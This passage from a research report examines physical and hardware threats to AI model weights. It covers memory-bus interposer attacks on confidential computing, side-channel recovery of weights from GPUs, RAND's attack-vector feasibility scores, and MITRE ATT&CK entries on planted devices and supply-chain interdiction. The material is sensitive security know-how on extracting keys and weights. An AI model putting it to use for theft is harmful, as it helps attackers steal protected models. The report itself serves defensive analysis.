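AMD and Intel, like NVIDIA, treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, and says the research does not change Intel's position.

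The companies' technical papers had excluded this kind of attack before anyone demonstrated these particular attacks, so the companies have not broken a written promise. But a buyer who knows only that confidential computing protects data from the cloud provider could easily assume that it also protects data from the provider's technicians.

Existing machines will stay vulnerable. Intel told the researchers that it cannot repair the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale. In September 2026, Sakurai judged that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic that year.

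### Proving who has the machine

Most responses since then try to prove that a trusted organization has possession of a server. In Sakurai's design, the organization signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it owns. A customer checks the usual attestation, then checks that the processor's number has a certificate. This adds about five milliseconds.

The check should stop a thief who extracts a key from a server at home. The chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from, which is not on the organization's list. An AI developer could apply the same rule in its KMS and release the weights' key only to processors it has registered.

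Cloud companies already offer some proof of this kind, but how much varies by provider. AMD lets them use an attestation key that shows which provider runs a machine. Microsoft's Azure signs a similar statement. When the Ritual engineer compared providers earlier in 2026, Google's reports for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines did not show that the machine was in a Google building. He said he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and produce a report that looked the same, though he had heard that Google was working on the problem.

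Intel has its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements. The engineer wrote that the tools for it had not yet shipped, but by September Sakurai was describing it as part of Intel's attestation software.

None of these schemes protects against someone who can open a registered server. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines, as well as hardware altered in the supply chain. A dishonest technician could extract the key from a registered processor, and forgeries made with it would carry an approved identity number. The owner can cancel the certificate, but only after learning of the theft. On Intel servers, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity and makes endorsements of the old one useless, so regular resets could limit how long a stolen key stays useful.

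Some newer attacks don't require touching the server. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how software alone could extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, then exploits a flaw in the circuit that controls access to its permanently stored secrets. This gives a remote attacker the kind of secret that the TEE.fail attack extracted from Intel machines. Milan is an older generation, and the attack does not automatically apply to newer chips.

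### Why the weights are harder to read than the keys

An interposer on an encrypted server records huge amounts of ciphertext, including ciphertext of the weights. The dictionary method is not much use against the weights because it works on what Intel calls "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values, such as a choice among 32 table entries. Each 16-byte encrypted block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to put in a dictionary.

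Yuan and colleagues found a way around this for some smaller models. As a neural network runs, it repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same addresses. Sometimes the ciphertext stays the same from one write to the next, which shows that the result did too. The researchers trained a second network to turn a record of these repeats into weights for a substitute model.

The substitutes do the same task as the original model but have different weights. In tests on tasks such as image recognition, they reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy, and the attacker needed to observe only one or a few runs of the original. But when a task has several categories, the method builds a separate substitute for each one. For a language model, every vocabulary entry would be a category, and there may be more than 100,000 of them, so the method is unlikely to work without major changes.

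Even without confidential computing, encrypting memory makes this kind of theft much harder, because an interposer could otherwise read the weights directly.

### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

Attackers can also learn weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use or radio emissions. Both vary slightly with the number of bits that flip when the chip replaces one number with another. To find one weight, an attacker who knows the model's input predicts how many bits would flip for each possible value of the weight, then compares the predictions with many measurements of power use or emissions. The predictions for the correct value should match best.

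Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method to recover weights from NVIDIA's Jetson devices, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They placed a probe close to the chip while it ran a version of EfficientNet, an image recognition network. Collecting the measurements took 10 days on the older device and one day on the newer one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) puts the total for the older device at about 15 million recordings.

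After that, the analysis took five or six minutes per weight. The standard small version of EfficientNet has about five million weights, so extracting them all at this pace would take one machine more than 50 years, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines. Extracting the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 at the same pace would take a million machines about 27 years.

The methods are improving. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that language models use for most of their arithmetic, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson. The attack typically needed a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer, instead of millions, partly because it combined several measurements that depended on the same weight. It also used inputs chosen to make the calculation easier, a technique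 that, according to the paper, won't work on language models.

The same team tested an attack on a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. The model ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with an antenna one meter away behind glass. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and tried to find the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They call the attack "not yet practical" and say metal shielding would stop it at this distance.

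*Guess My Weight* (2026), published in October, used power measurements to recover a single 32-bit weight.

| Experiment | Hardware | Model | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | NVIDIA Jetson | Image network with millions of weights | Individual weights, at five to six minutes each |
| *Kraken*, near the chip | NVIDIA Jetson | Two-layer image network | All 288 weights of one layer |
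| *Kraken*, one meter away | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Language model with about a billion weights | One weight exactly, and short lists for two others |

None of these experiments targeted a data center accelerator. The newer Jetson has eight of the processing units that do a GPU's arithmetic, while an H100 has 132, and the signals from units working in parallel mask one another. A frontier model also runs on several accelerators, so the attacker would have to measure each of them. NVIDIA responded to the *BarraCUDA* findings by advising users to prevent physical access.

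### What a slow leak can carry

An attacker with a side channel that leaks 1,000 bits per second without errors could extract a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. Extracting two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about 500 years.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption or attestation key | 256 bits | 0.26 seconds |
| 20-character password | 160 bits | 0.16 seconds |
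| Small set of fine-tuning changes | 40 megabytes | 3.7 days |
| Full model weights | 2 terabytes | About 500 years |

The third row applies when a company adapts a model that anyone can download. An attacker can download most of the weights and needs to steal only the changes, which Horvath and colleagues identify as the more realistic target for side channels. A developer that trains its own model from scratch does not have this weakness.

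A channel would have to run at about 500 kilobits per second to carry two terabytes within a year. The side-channel experiments are far slower. *BarraCUDA* recovered one 16-bit weight every six minutes, or about 0.04 bits per second, not counting the days of measurement.

A slow physical leak therefore mainly threatens keys and passwords, especially the decryption keys, attestation keys and administrator logins that can unlock the weights. If the developer discovers the leak and changes the key, the thief can still use the old key to decrypt any copy that was encrypted with it.

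## How do RAND's catalogs rate physical and hardware routes?

Experiments such as TEE.fail show that an attack can work, but not how likely a given attacker is to succeed with it. RAND's 2024 catalog tries to estimate that likelihood for 38 attack vectors and five grades of attacker. At least nine of the vectors are physical or can involve hardware, and states score much higher than criminals on most of these. The scores are easy to misread because each covers only one step toward the weights, taken against a weakly defended company.

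### How the researchers built the list

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in government national security roles, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. None was listed as a specialist in hardware or physical security, though some may have known those fields well.

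The researchers collected possible attack vectors from these experts and from published sources. They kept a vector if it met any of three conditions:

- They found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.
- Several experts said that real cases existed but were not public.

The last condition allows methods that only a few states use. It also means readers must sometimes accept the experts' judgment without proof.

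The experts first estimated how feasible each vector was. The researchers then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are rounded judgments of the experts' central opinion, not exact averages.

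RAND also discarded estimates that contradicted known cases. For example, if criminals had used a method several times, an expert could not rate it as infeasible for criminals. Successful attacks can show that a score is too low, but there is little evidence to show that one is too high, because no one publishes a list of failed or abandoned break-ins. Any bias from this rule would therefore push the scores up.

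### Five grades of attacker

RAND's five grades of operational capacity (OC) describe operations by their people, time and money.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
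| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

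An insider at OC3 has far less money and expertise than a gang, but already has access to sensitive systems.

The grade depends on the operation as well as the organization behind it. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A developer could therefore go from facing OC4 to facing OC5 if a state already interested in its weights made them a top priority.

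Specialists in physical operations and in recruiting human sources first appear at OC4. RAND defines the lower grades mainly by their information security skills, and that definition alone would give them low scores for breaking into buildings.

### The scores

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. Nevo and colleagues score nine physical and hardware vectors as follows.

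| Attack vector | What it covers | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Reaching a server by breaking in, by deception or through a service job | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Placed portable devices | Leaving USB drives or similar devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Devices in other locations | Reaching laptops and phones in homes, hotels and airports | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
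| Evading physical access control | Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating hardware security | Extracting secrets from tamper-resistant devices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Sending trained agents who may use violence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Seizing a site with soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Side channels | Reading secrets from power use, radio emissions or sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
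| Services and equipment | Corrupting hardware, software or services from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the whole catalog, nine vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for a state. (RAND counts eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary.) Five of the nine are in the table above: evading access control, penetrating hardware security, armed break-ins, military takeovers and side channels. Going by RAND's scores, a company could give these five a low priority only if it worries about criminals but not states.

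Physical access also accounts for much of the difference between an ordinary state operation (OC4) and a top-priority one (OC5). Only six of the 38 vectors gain two points between OC4 and OC5. Three of them are evading access control, armed break-ins, and reaching an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. The other three work through people or institutions, for example by training an agent to get a job at the company. OC4 already scores 4 or 5 on much conventional hacking, so a bigger budget can raise those scores only a little.

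Criminals usually have easier options than entering a building. An OC3 attacker scores 3 for direct physical access, 4 for bribery and 5 for social engineering (tricking staff into helping). Planting a device for someone to find and plug in also scores 4, and it costs little. That score stays at 4 for both grades of state operation, perhaps because success depends mostly on the victim. RAND notes that people very commonly plug in devices they find, and that the trick is likely to work unless a clear policy forbids plugging them in or the computers reject unknown devices.

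### What a score measures

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defenses, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. An attacker should have worse odds against a developer with better protection. If a vector targets a particular defense, however, its scores are for a victim that has that defense. OC5's score of 3 for penetrating hardware security is therefore its chance of success against a protected device. This makes some rows hard to compare, because a 3 is harder to achieve against a tamper-resistant chip than against an ordinary office.

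Each score also includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and risk. For example, Nevo and colleagues write that a military takeover is not too difficult for organizations with the necessary forces, yet they score it at only 2 for OC5. The low score must mostly reflect fear of retaliation. In a crisis, a foreign government's willingness could change much faster than its abilities.

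RAND points out that when a site is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to break in and face almost no risk itself.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if other steps remain. Minor gains, such as control of a random company device with no useful permissions, don't count. OC5's score of 5 for evading access control thus means a better than 80 percent chance of getting past locks, cameras or alarms in a way that helps the theft, which is not the same as the chance of leaving with the weights.

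RAND gives no probability for a complete theft. Multiplying its scores would not give a reliable estimate, because each score already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out any attacks that must come first. For example, the score for extracting a secret from a protected chip should already reflect the difficulty of reaching the chip, so multiplying it by a score for entering the building would count that difficulty twice.

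Nevo and colleagues are also inconsistent about whose chances they are estimating. In a note under their table, they describe the score as applying to an arbitrary actor within a grade, but in their longer explanation they describe it as applying to the actor in that grade who is best at the attack. The difference matters most at OC3, where a disgruntled technician may be able to walk up to a server while a hacking gang on another continent may have no realistic way to reach it. If the score is for the technician, it greatly overstates the danger from the gang.

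### Repeated attempts

A score applies to one operation, but a determined attacker may try several times. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, three independent attempts give 1 − 0.5³, or an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success. A vector that scores 3 for a single attempt would then score 5. A score of 3 spans 40 to 60 percent, so the chance over three attempts is between 78 and 94 percent.

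Repetition matters even more for vectors with a score of 1, which RAND describes as likely infeasible. If each attempt had a 15 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80 percent of the time. RAND generally begins to recommend defenses against a vector at the security level where the matching attacker scores above 1. A developer who followed this rule strictly might have no specific protection against an attack that a persistent opponent would probably complete. However, RAND also adjusted its security levels after further talks with experts.

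Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose half of all companies block unknown USB devices. A planted drive has a 50 percent chance of working at a company picked at random, but if that company blocks unknown devices, planting ten more drives won't help. A failed attempt may also alert the guards. Repetition helps attackers most when they can change the method or choose another site that holds the same weights.

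### Scores that fit the evidence poorly

RAND gives armed break-ins a score of 1 for every attacker below a state, even though its example is the robbery of C I Host in Chicago. RAND's definition of success may partly explain the low score, because stealing servers does not necessarily bring a thief closer to the weights. But OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist groups as well as hackers, and it is hard to see why such groups would have so little chance against an average company.

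The score for evading access control has a similar problem. Nevo and colleagues cite cases in which researchers found ways to open hotel room locks and activists gained access to hundreds of thousands of security cameras. The report doesn't indicate that any of these people worked for a state, but the score is 1 for all attackers below OC4. A hotel lock is probably easier to defeat than a data center's, but the scores are for attacks on an ordinary company with basic defenses.

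Cases like these can suggest that a score is too low, but they can't establish the right one. That would require knowing how many attempts failed and how many attackers considered the route and chose another.

Some scores may also be out of date, since they describe what was feasible in 2024. The researchers put an asterisk beside the vectors they thought could change very rapidly, but none of the nine in the table above has one. In 2025, the TEE.fail team extracted attestation keys from servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, which is within an OC1 budget. RAND had expected that probably only large organizations carrying out physical attacks at scale would learn to penetrate hardware security.

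The comparison is loose, because RAND was thinking mainly of specialized security chips and TEE.fail attacked the encrypted memory of ordinary server processors. TEE.fail also involved much more expertise than an amateur has, and full control of the machines, so it does not show that OC1 attackers could do the same in someone else's data center. But an OC3 gang with a dishonest technician could plausibly have both the skill and the access, so OC3's score of 1 should be reconsidered.

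### Why interdiction has no score

RAND places interdiction, the interception and alteration of equipment such as servers, under "services and equipment the organization uses", a vector that also covers operating systems, chat software, printers and the wiring in the walls. Its scores therefore don't show how likely a state is to intercept a server and alter it.

The 2024 report gives ten examples for this vector, and none of them is an interdiction. One, the secret purchase of Crypto AG, did involve hardware. Others include SolarWinds, in which attackers corrupted a software company's product to reach its customers, and a breach of the retailer Target that began with its heating and cooling system. Attackers also broke into a login provider and used a stolen cryptographic key to read email. These attacks require very different skills from those needed to open a crate and solder a chip to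 a board.

A vector this broad succeeds if any method within it succeeds, so its score is only an upper limit for each method. OC3's score of 4 is plausible for software, since criminal gangs have corrupted software many times. But it is no reason to think that a gang has a 60 to 80 percent chance of intercepting a particular server, altering it and getting it delivered without anyone noticing. For states, the NSA's own accounts are better evidence than the score, although they don't give a success rate.

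Tampering with accelerators also appears under "intentional ML supply chain compromise" (ML is machine learning), which has the same scores, from 1 for OC1 to 5 for OC4 and OC5. This vector covers accelerator hardware, training data and software together, and all three of its examples concern software. The catalog therefore mentions hardware tampering in two places but doesn't rate it separately in either.

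*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reprints the list of vectors without the scores. It also proposes that the US Department of Commerce track AI components from manufacture to deployment, including shipping routes and handling procedures, to find points where someone could tamper with them. This tracking would help to rate interdiction separately, because its odds depend heavily on who holds the equipment and for how long.

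### The 2026 catalog

RAND published a second catalog, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), on July 20, 2026. It covers the theft of methods and design knowledge instead of weights. An attacker can steal an idea by overhearing a conversation or photographing a whiteboard, so it puts more emphasis on surveillance and people.

The later catalog has 44 vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 list. The researchers describe 38 of these as inherited and six as new, but only about 30 have a clear counterpart in the 2024 list. Several old vectors are gone, including the separate entry for the machine learning supply chain, and several additions are not marked as new.

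The physical access category grew from seven vectors to nine. One addition is the removal of devices and storage by an employee or intruder. This matters for weights too, because a drive may hold an unencrypted checkpoint. The 2024 catalog covered this risk only indirectly, through its entries on direct access and on less secure copies of data.

The other addition is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. An attacker can't copy a model's weights this way but might see a password as someone types it.

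The new catalog adds a supply-chain vector called front operations, in which an intelligence service sets up a false supplier or contractor. It also discusses interdiction openly, citing the NSA's interception of equipment bound for Syria, and notes that manufacturers, carriers and integrators may not know the goods have been altered. But it still places interdiction under services and equipment.

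The experts did separate hardware from software when they discussed supply chains. They rated software attacks as highly feasible for attackers at every grade, because so much AI development depends on open-source code that outsiders can corrupt. They judged hardware compromise to be much harder for OC1 and OC2, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-running presence, which most amateurs lack. This suggests that the 2024 score for services and equipment mainly reflects software. The experts' judgments don't show how well OC3 would do with hardware, and the combined score is most likely to mislead for that grade.

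Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the full scores are in Appendix D, but that appendix covers dividing sensitive information into compartments. The report's list of tables includes no table of scores. The 2024 figures are therefore the only complete set for these routes in RAND's two reports.

Even if the new scores were available, they might not be comparable with the old ones. The researchers say they followed the 2024 method, but they asked experts to rate each attack as either feasible or not, then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The new scores therefore depend on how many experts consider an attack feasible, while the 2024 scores estimate how often it would succeed. If every expert thought an attack had a 30 percent chance of success and called that feasible, it could score 5 under the new method but would score 2 under the old one.

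Other catalogs are less detailed about physical routes. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), has an entry for side channels. But it treats "system compromise" as one event that can lead to any kind of attack, so it does not help a security team compare a burglary with a corrupted supplier.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts behind the 2024 scores mostly agreed about conventional hacking, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human sources and unusual ways of reaching data. Side channels were among the most disputed vectors. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Both disagreements make the scores for physical attacks by states uncertain, and these scores matter most to a developer protecting its weights from a foreign government.

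Nevo and colleagues do not publish the spread of opinion behind each score. A score of 3 could mean that every expert put the chance near 50 percent, or that half said 10 percent and the other half said 90. In the second case, a useful next step would be to find out what one group knows that the other doesn't.

RAND argues that the estimates may be too low overall, because many state operations stay secret and the experts probably had not heard of every method. States also reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than an outsider would calculate. These are good reasons to expect underestimates for states, but they do not show which scores are wrong or by how much.

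The 2026 study suggests that the disagreement stems partly from professional background. Its 20 participants included three specialists in hardware security, three in human intelligence and one in supply-chain attacks. Some participants with a traditional cybersecurity background questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as shielding against emissions, were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

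The intelligence specialists may know of operations that have never become public, or their work may lead them to overestimate how common such operations are. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but either way the choice of experts could change a score. A panel made up mostly of former intelligence officers might have given a 4 to a physical vector that RAND scores at 2.

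## What do the kill chain and MITRE's technique catalog say about hardware?

RAND wrote its catalogs for AI developers, but many security teams describe intrusions with two older, more general tools, the cyber kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK. Both come from efforts to protect company networks against hackers. The only attacker hardware mentioned in the kill chain's seven stages is a USB drive. ATT&CK covers more, including planted devices, altered equipment and malicious firmware, but its entry on equipment altered before delivery lists no real cases.

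### The seven stages

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin set out the kill chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* while working at Lockheed Martin. They took the term from US military doctrine, in which a force must find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, attack, and assess the result. A failure at any step interrupts the process, and they argued that the same is true of an intrusion.

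| Stage | What the attacker does | One defense the paper suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and researches them, often on public websites | Analysis of visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Packs remote-control software together with code that exploits a flaw, often in a PDF or Office file | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target | Alert staff |
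| Exploitation | Makes the code run, through a software flaw or by tricking a user | Software patches |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor to keep access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Connects the infected machine to a server the attacker controls | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Usually collects data and sends it out | Audit logs |

Hutchins and colleagues designed the kill chain to stop well-resourced groups that attack the same organizations for years. They objected that ordinary incident response starts only after a break-in and assumes that a fixable flaw caused it. They wanted defenders to study every attempt, including failed ones, to find out what the attackers reuse.

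In their example, defenders block an attack in December and discover that it uses a previously unknown exploit. In March the attackers get past the earlier defenses with new packaging and a new delivery route, but they fail again because they reuse the exploit. By June the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control. An attack succeeds only if every stage works, so the defenders can stop it by breaking any one of them.

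Lockheed Martin's incident team found that between 2004 and 2010 such groups most often delivered malware through email attachments, websites and USB drives. The paper defines command and control as an infected machine contacting a server on the internet.

### How ATT&CK works

ATT&CK grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's network, in which one team imitated real attackers and another tried to detect them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for doing something, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique as a way to do it. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Procedure examples describe how a named group, piece of malware or campaign has used a technique. MITRE also gives mitigations, which can prevent a technique from working, and advice on detecting it.

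The first public version of MITRE's catalog, in 2015, had 96 techniques and covered only what intruders do after they break into Windows networks. Version 20 came out on October 13, 2026. Its section on company networks, called Enterprise, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

MITRE describes ATT&CK as based on real-world observations, but its rule for admitting a technique is looser than that suggests. Strom and colleagues list four grades of evidence:

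- Public sources report that attackers have used the technique.
- Non-public sources report its use, and the technique itself is publicly known.
- Attackers are probably using it, but sensitivities about sources keep the evidence scarce.
- No source reports its use, but researchers have published it and MITRE thinks attackers are likely to adopt it.

The last grade includes methods known only from red teams, specialists hired to test a company's defenses by attacking it. ATT&CK can therefore list a technique that has no known victim.

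MITRE is stricter about procedure examples, which need a public source and can't be based on leaked or classified information. This rule has a large effect on hardware, because the best evidence of interdiction is the NSA newsletter that Snowden leaked. MITRE can describe the method, but it can't cite the newsletter as proof that anyone has used it.

Seven entries cover most of the physical and hardware routes.

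| Entry | Tactic | Platforms | Procedure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware Additions (T1200) | Initial Access | Linux, Windows, macOS | 1: DarkVishnya |
| Wi-Fi Networks (T1669) | Initial Access | Linux, Windows, macOS, network devices | 2: APT28 and one of its campaigns |
| Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Initial Access | Linux, Windows, macOS | None |
| Pre-OS Boot: System Firmware (T1542.001) | Persistence, Stealth | Windows, network devices | 3: Hacking Team's rootkit, LoJax, Mebromi |
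| Firmware Corruption (T1495) | Impact | Linux, Windows, macOS, network devices | 3: Bad Rabbit, TrickBot, attacks on Polish energy infrastructure |
| Replication Through Removable Media (T1091) | Initial Access, Lateral Movement | Windows | 28, including Stuxnet |
| Exfiltration Over Physical Medium: Exfiltration over USB (T1052.001) | Exfiltration | Linux, Windows, macOS | 7, including Agent.btz |

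Persistence means keeping access, Lateral Movement means spreading from one machine to another, and Impact means damage or disruption.

### Planted devices

MITRE's *Hardware Additions* (2018) covers attackers who physically connect a device to a computer or network to get in. It mentions devices that tap or alter network traffic, type commands as if they were keyboards, add a Wi-Fi access point, or read kernel memory directly. MITRE last revised the entry in October 2025 and has not divided it into sub-techniques.

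MITRE calls public references to attackers using such devices "scarce", though it notes that many red teams use them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center that MITRE runs, keeps a copy of version 8.2 that contains the same remark. The remark was still there in 2026, eleven major versions later.

The technique's one example is DarkVishnya. MITRE created the technique's ATT&CK entry in April 2018, nearly eight months before the Russian security company Kaspersky announced the case on December 6, so DarkVishnya can't have been the public evidence that prompted the entry.

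Kaspersky's *DarkVishnya* describes thefts from at least eight banks in Eastern Europe, which the company investigated in 2017 and 2018. In each case, someone posing as, for example, a courier or a job applicant entered one of the bank's buildings and connected a device to the local network. The building was sometimes a regional office or an office in another country. Meeting rooms were convenient because some had tables with built-in network sockets.

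The thieves used a cheap laptop, a Raspberry Pi or a Bash Bunny, which is an attack tool about the size of a USB stick. The device showed up on the bank's systems as an unknown computer, a flash drive or a keyboard. The thieves could control it remotely through a mobile modem.

The attackers then searched the network for shared folders and other open resources to find the machines the bank used for payments. They guessed passwords or captured them from network traffic. Where a firewall blocked them, they tunneled through computers that it allowed to connect. After logging into a payment machine, they installed remote access software and ran much of their malicious code without saving it as files, which got around controls that let only approved programs run.

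Kaspersky estimated the damage at tens of millions of dollars. Vijayan reports in *Criminals Use Locally Connected Devices to Attack, Loot Banks* that some of the money was stolen through fraudulent cash machine withdrawals. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. MITRE lists DarkVishnya as a group, but Kaspersky used the name for the series of attacks, and more than one gang may have been involved.

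MITRE's single procedure example covers at least eight banks, so counting examples understates how often this has happened. A Kaspersky expert quoted by ITWeb, a South African technology site, called such cases rare but said there had been similar ones in Latin America. The Raspberry Pi that Group-IB found in an Indonesian bank also seems to fit, but MITRE did not list it in the 2025 revision.

MITRE also files some hardware cases elsewhere, because it classifies them by what the attacker did instead of by the equipment. The criminal group FIN7 mailed USB devices that acted as keyboards, a method included in Hardware Additions (T1200), but MITRE lists FIN7 under removable media. MITRE's *Adversary-in-the-Middle* (2024) covers APT28's use of a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a portable device that can imitate a trusted wireless network. A security team that looked only at T1200 would miss both cases.

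For prevention, MITRE recommends making devices prove their identity before they can join the network, giving network addresses only to registered devices, and having security software block unknown accessories. For detection, it suggests looking for cases where a computer recognizes a new device and, soon afterward, the same user's session starts new programs or the system opens a new drive. Sudden keystrokes or a request for a network address would be further grounds for suspicion. A laptop plugged into a meeting room table isn't attached to any of the company's computers, so defenders could detect it only through network records.

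### An older entry about the person

MITRE once had a separate entry for bringing in such a device, T1387, *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism*. It belonged to PRE-ATT&CK, a companion catalog from 2017 about what attackers do before they have access to a network. MITRE has since deprecated the entry and now refers readers to Hardware Additions "where appropriate".

MITRE moved other PRE-ATT&CK entries elsewhere. A related one, T1336, covered how attackers set up their own equipment. MITRE merged its content into the Enterprise section and kept the original text in an archive of version 7, according to a MITRE notice reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center.

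With T1387 gone, MITRE now classifies carrying in a device as the first step of the intrusion instead of preparation for it. It also emphasizes the equipment more than the unauthorized person. Neither of the two mitigations for Hardware Additions involves guards, visitor checks or locked rooms.

In March 2025 MITRE added a sub-technique for hardware that attackers install after breaking in. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) describes small devices, such as TinyPilot and PiKVM, that let someone use a computer's screen, keyboard and mouse remotely. Administrators use them legitimately, so a company's rules may allow them. They give an attacker some of the control that a baseboard management controller (BMC) would, and a second way in if the owner closes the first. MITRE suggests detecting them by looking for the names and serial numbers they report when connected.

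### Access by Wi-Fi

MITRE's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) is the entry that explicitly mentions "close access operations". Its examples are APT28 (a common name for hackers from Russia's GRU) and a campaign called Nearest Neighbor. APT28 has used open Wi-Fi networks to reach devices connected to them, much as US prosecutors allege GRU officers did in Rio and Lausanne. MITRE created the entry in February 2025, almost seven years after Dutch agents caught a GRU team beside the OPCW's headquarters.

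In the Nearest Neighbor attack, hackers remotely broke into computers at organizations close to the target and used their wireless adapters to join the target's Wi-Fi. The security company Volexity, quoted by SecurityWeek, said that this amounted to a close-access operation without the risk of arrest. The case makes it harder to treat distance as a defense, because a remote attacker can connect through any neighbor's poorly protected laptop.

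MITRE recommends requiring extra login steps for Wi-Fi, encrypting traffic, and putting wireless and wired devices on separate networks. Signs of an attack include repeated failed logins and connections from unfamiliar devices.

### Equipment altered before delivery

MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) includes a sub-technique for hardware altered before the buyer receives it. MITRE warns that a backdoor added this way can be hard to detect and give the attacker a high degree of control, and that it could be in a server, workstation, network equipment or accessory. The sub-technique's entry lists no procedure examples. It omits the Supermicro story, which MITRE presents as a discovery in its separate list of attack patterns.

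MITRE's broader entry on supply chains lists "shipment interdiction" as one form of compromise, according to a copy hosted by the security company Y-Security. MITRE has sub-techniques for corrupted development tools, software and hardware, but none for interdiction. It also says that attackers have often focused on software.

In April 2025 MITRE still advised buyers to inspect hardware physically for tampering and to compare its startup code with a known good version. In October it replaced the detection notes throughout ATT&CK with a more structured format, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains, and the advice about physical inspection disappeared from this entry. In the new text, still in place in August 2026, MITRE tells defenders to monitor the running machine for unexpected firmware versions, failed signature checks, parts that don't match the inventory, and failed attestation. It lists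 one mitigation, verifying the startup code with a security chip.

These checks could catch altered firmware but would probably miss an added part that the computer doesn't detect, such as the radio in the NSA's tool for HP servers. MITRE may have omitted visual inspection because its new format presents detection advice as patterns that software can find in logs, and visual inspection doesn't produce such patterns.

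### Firmware

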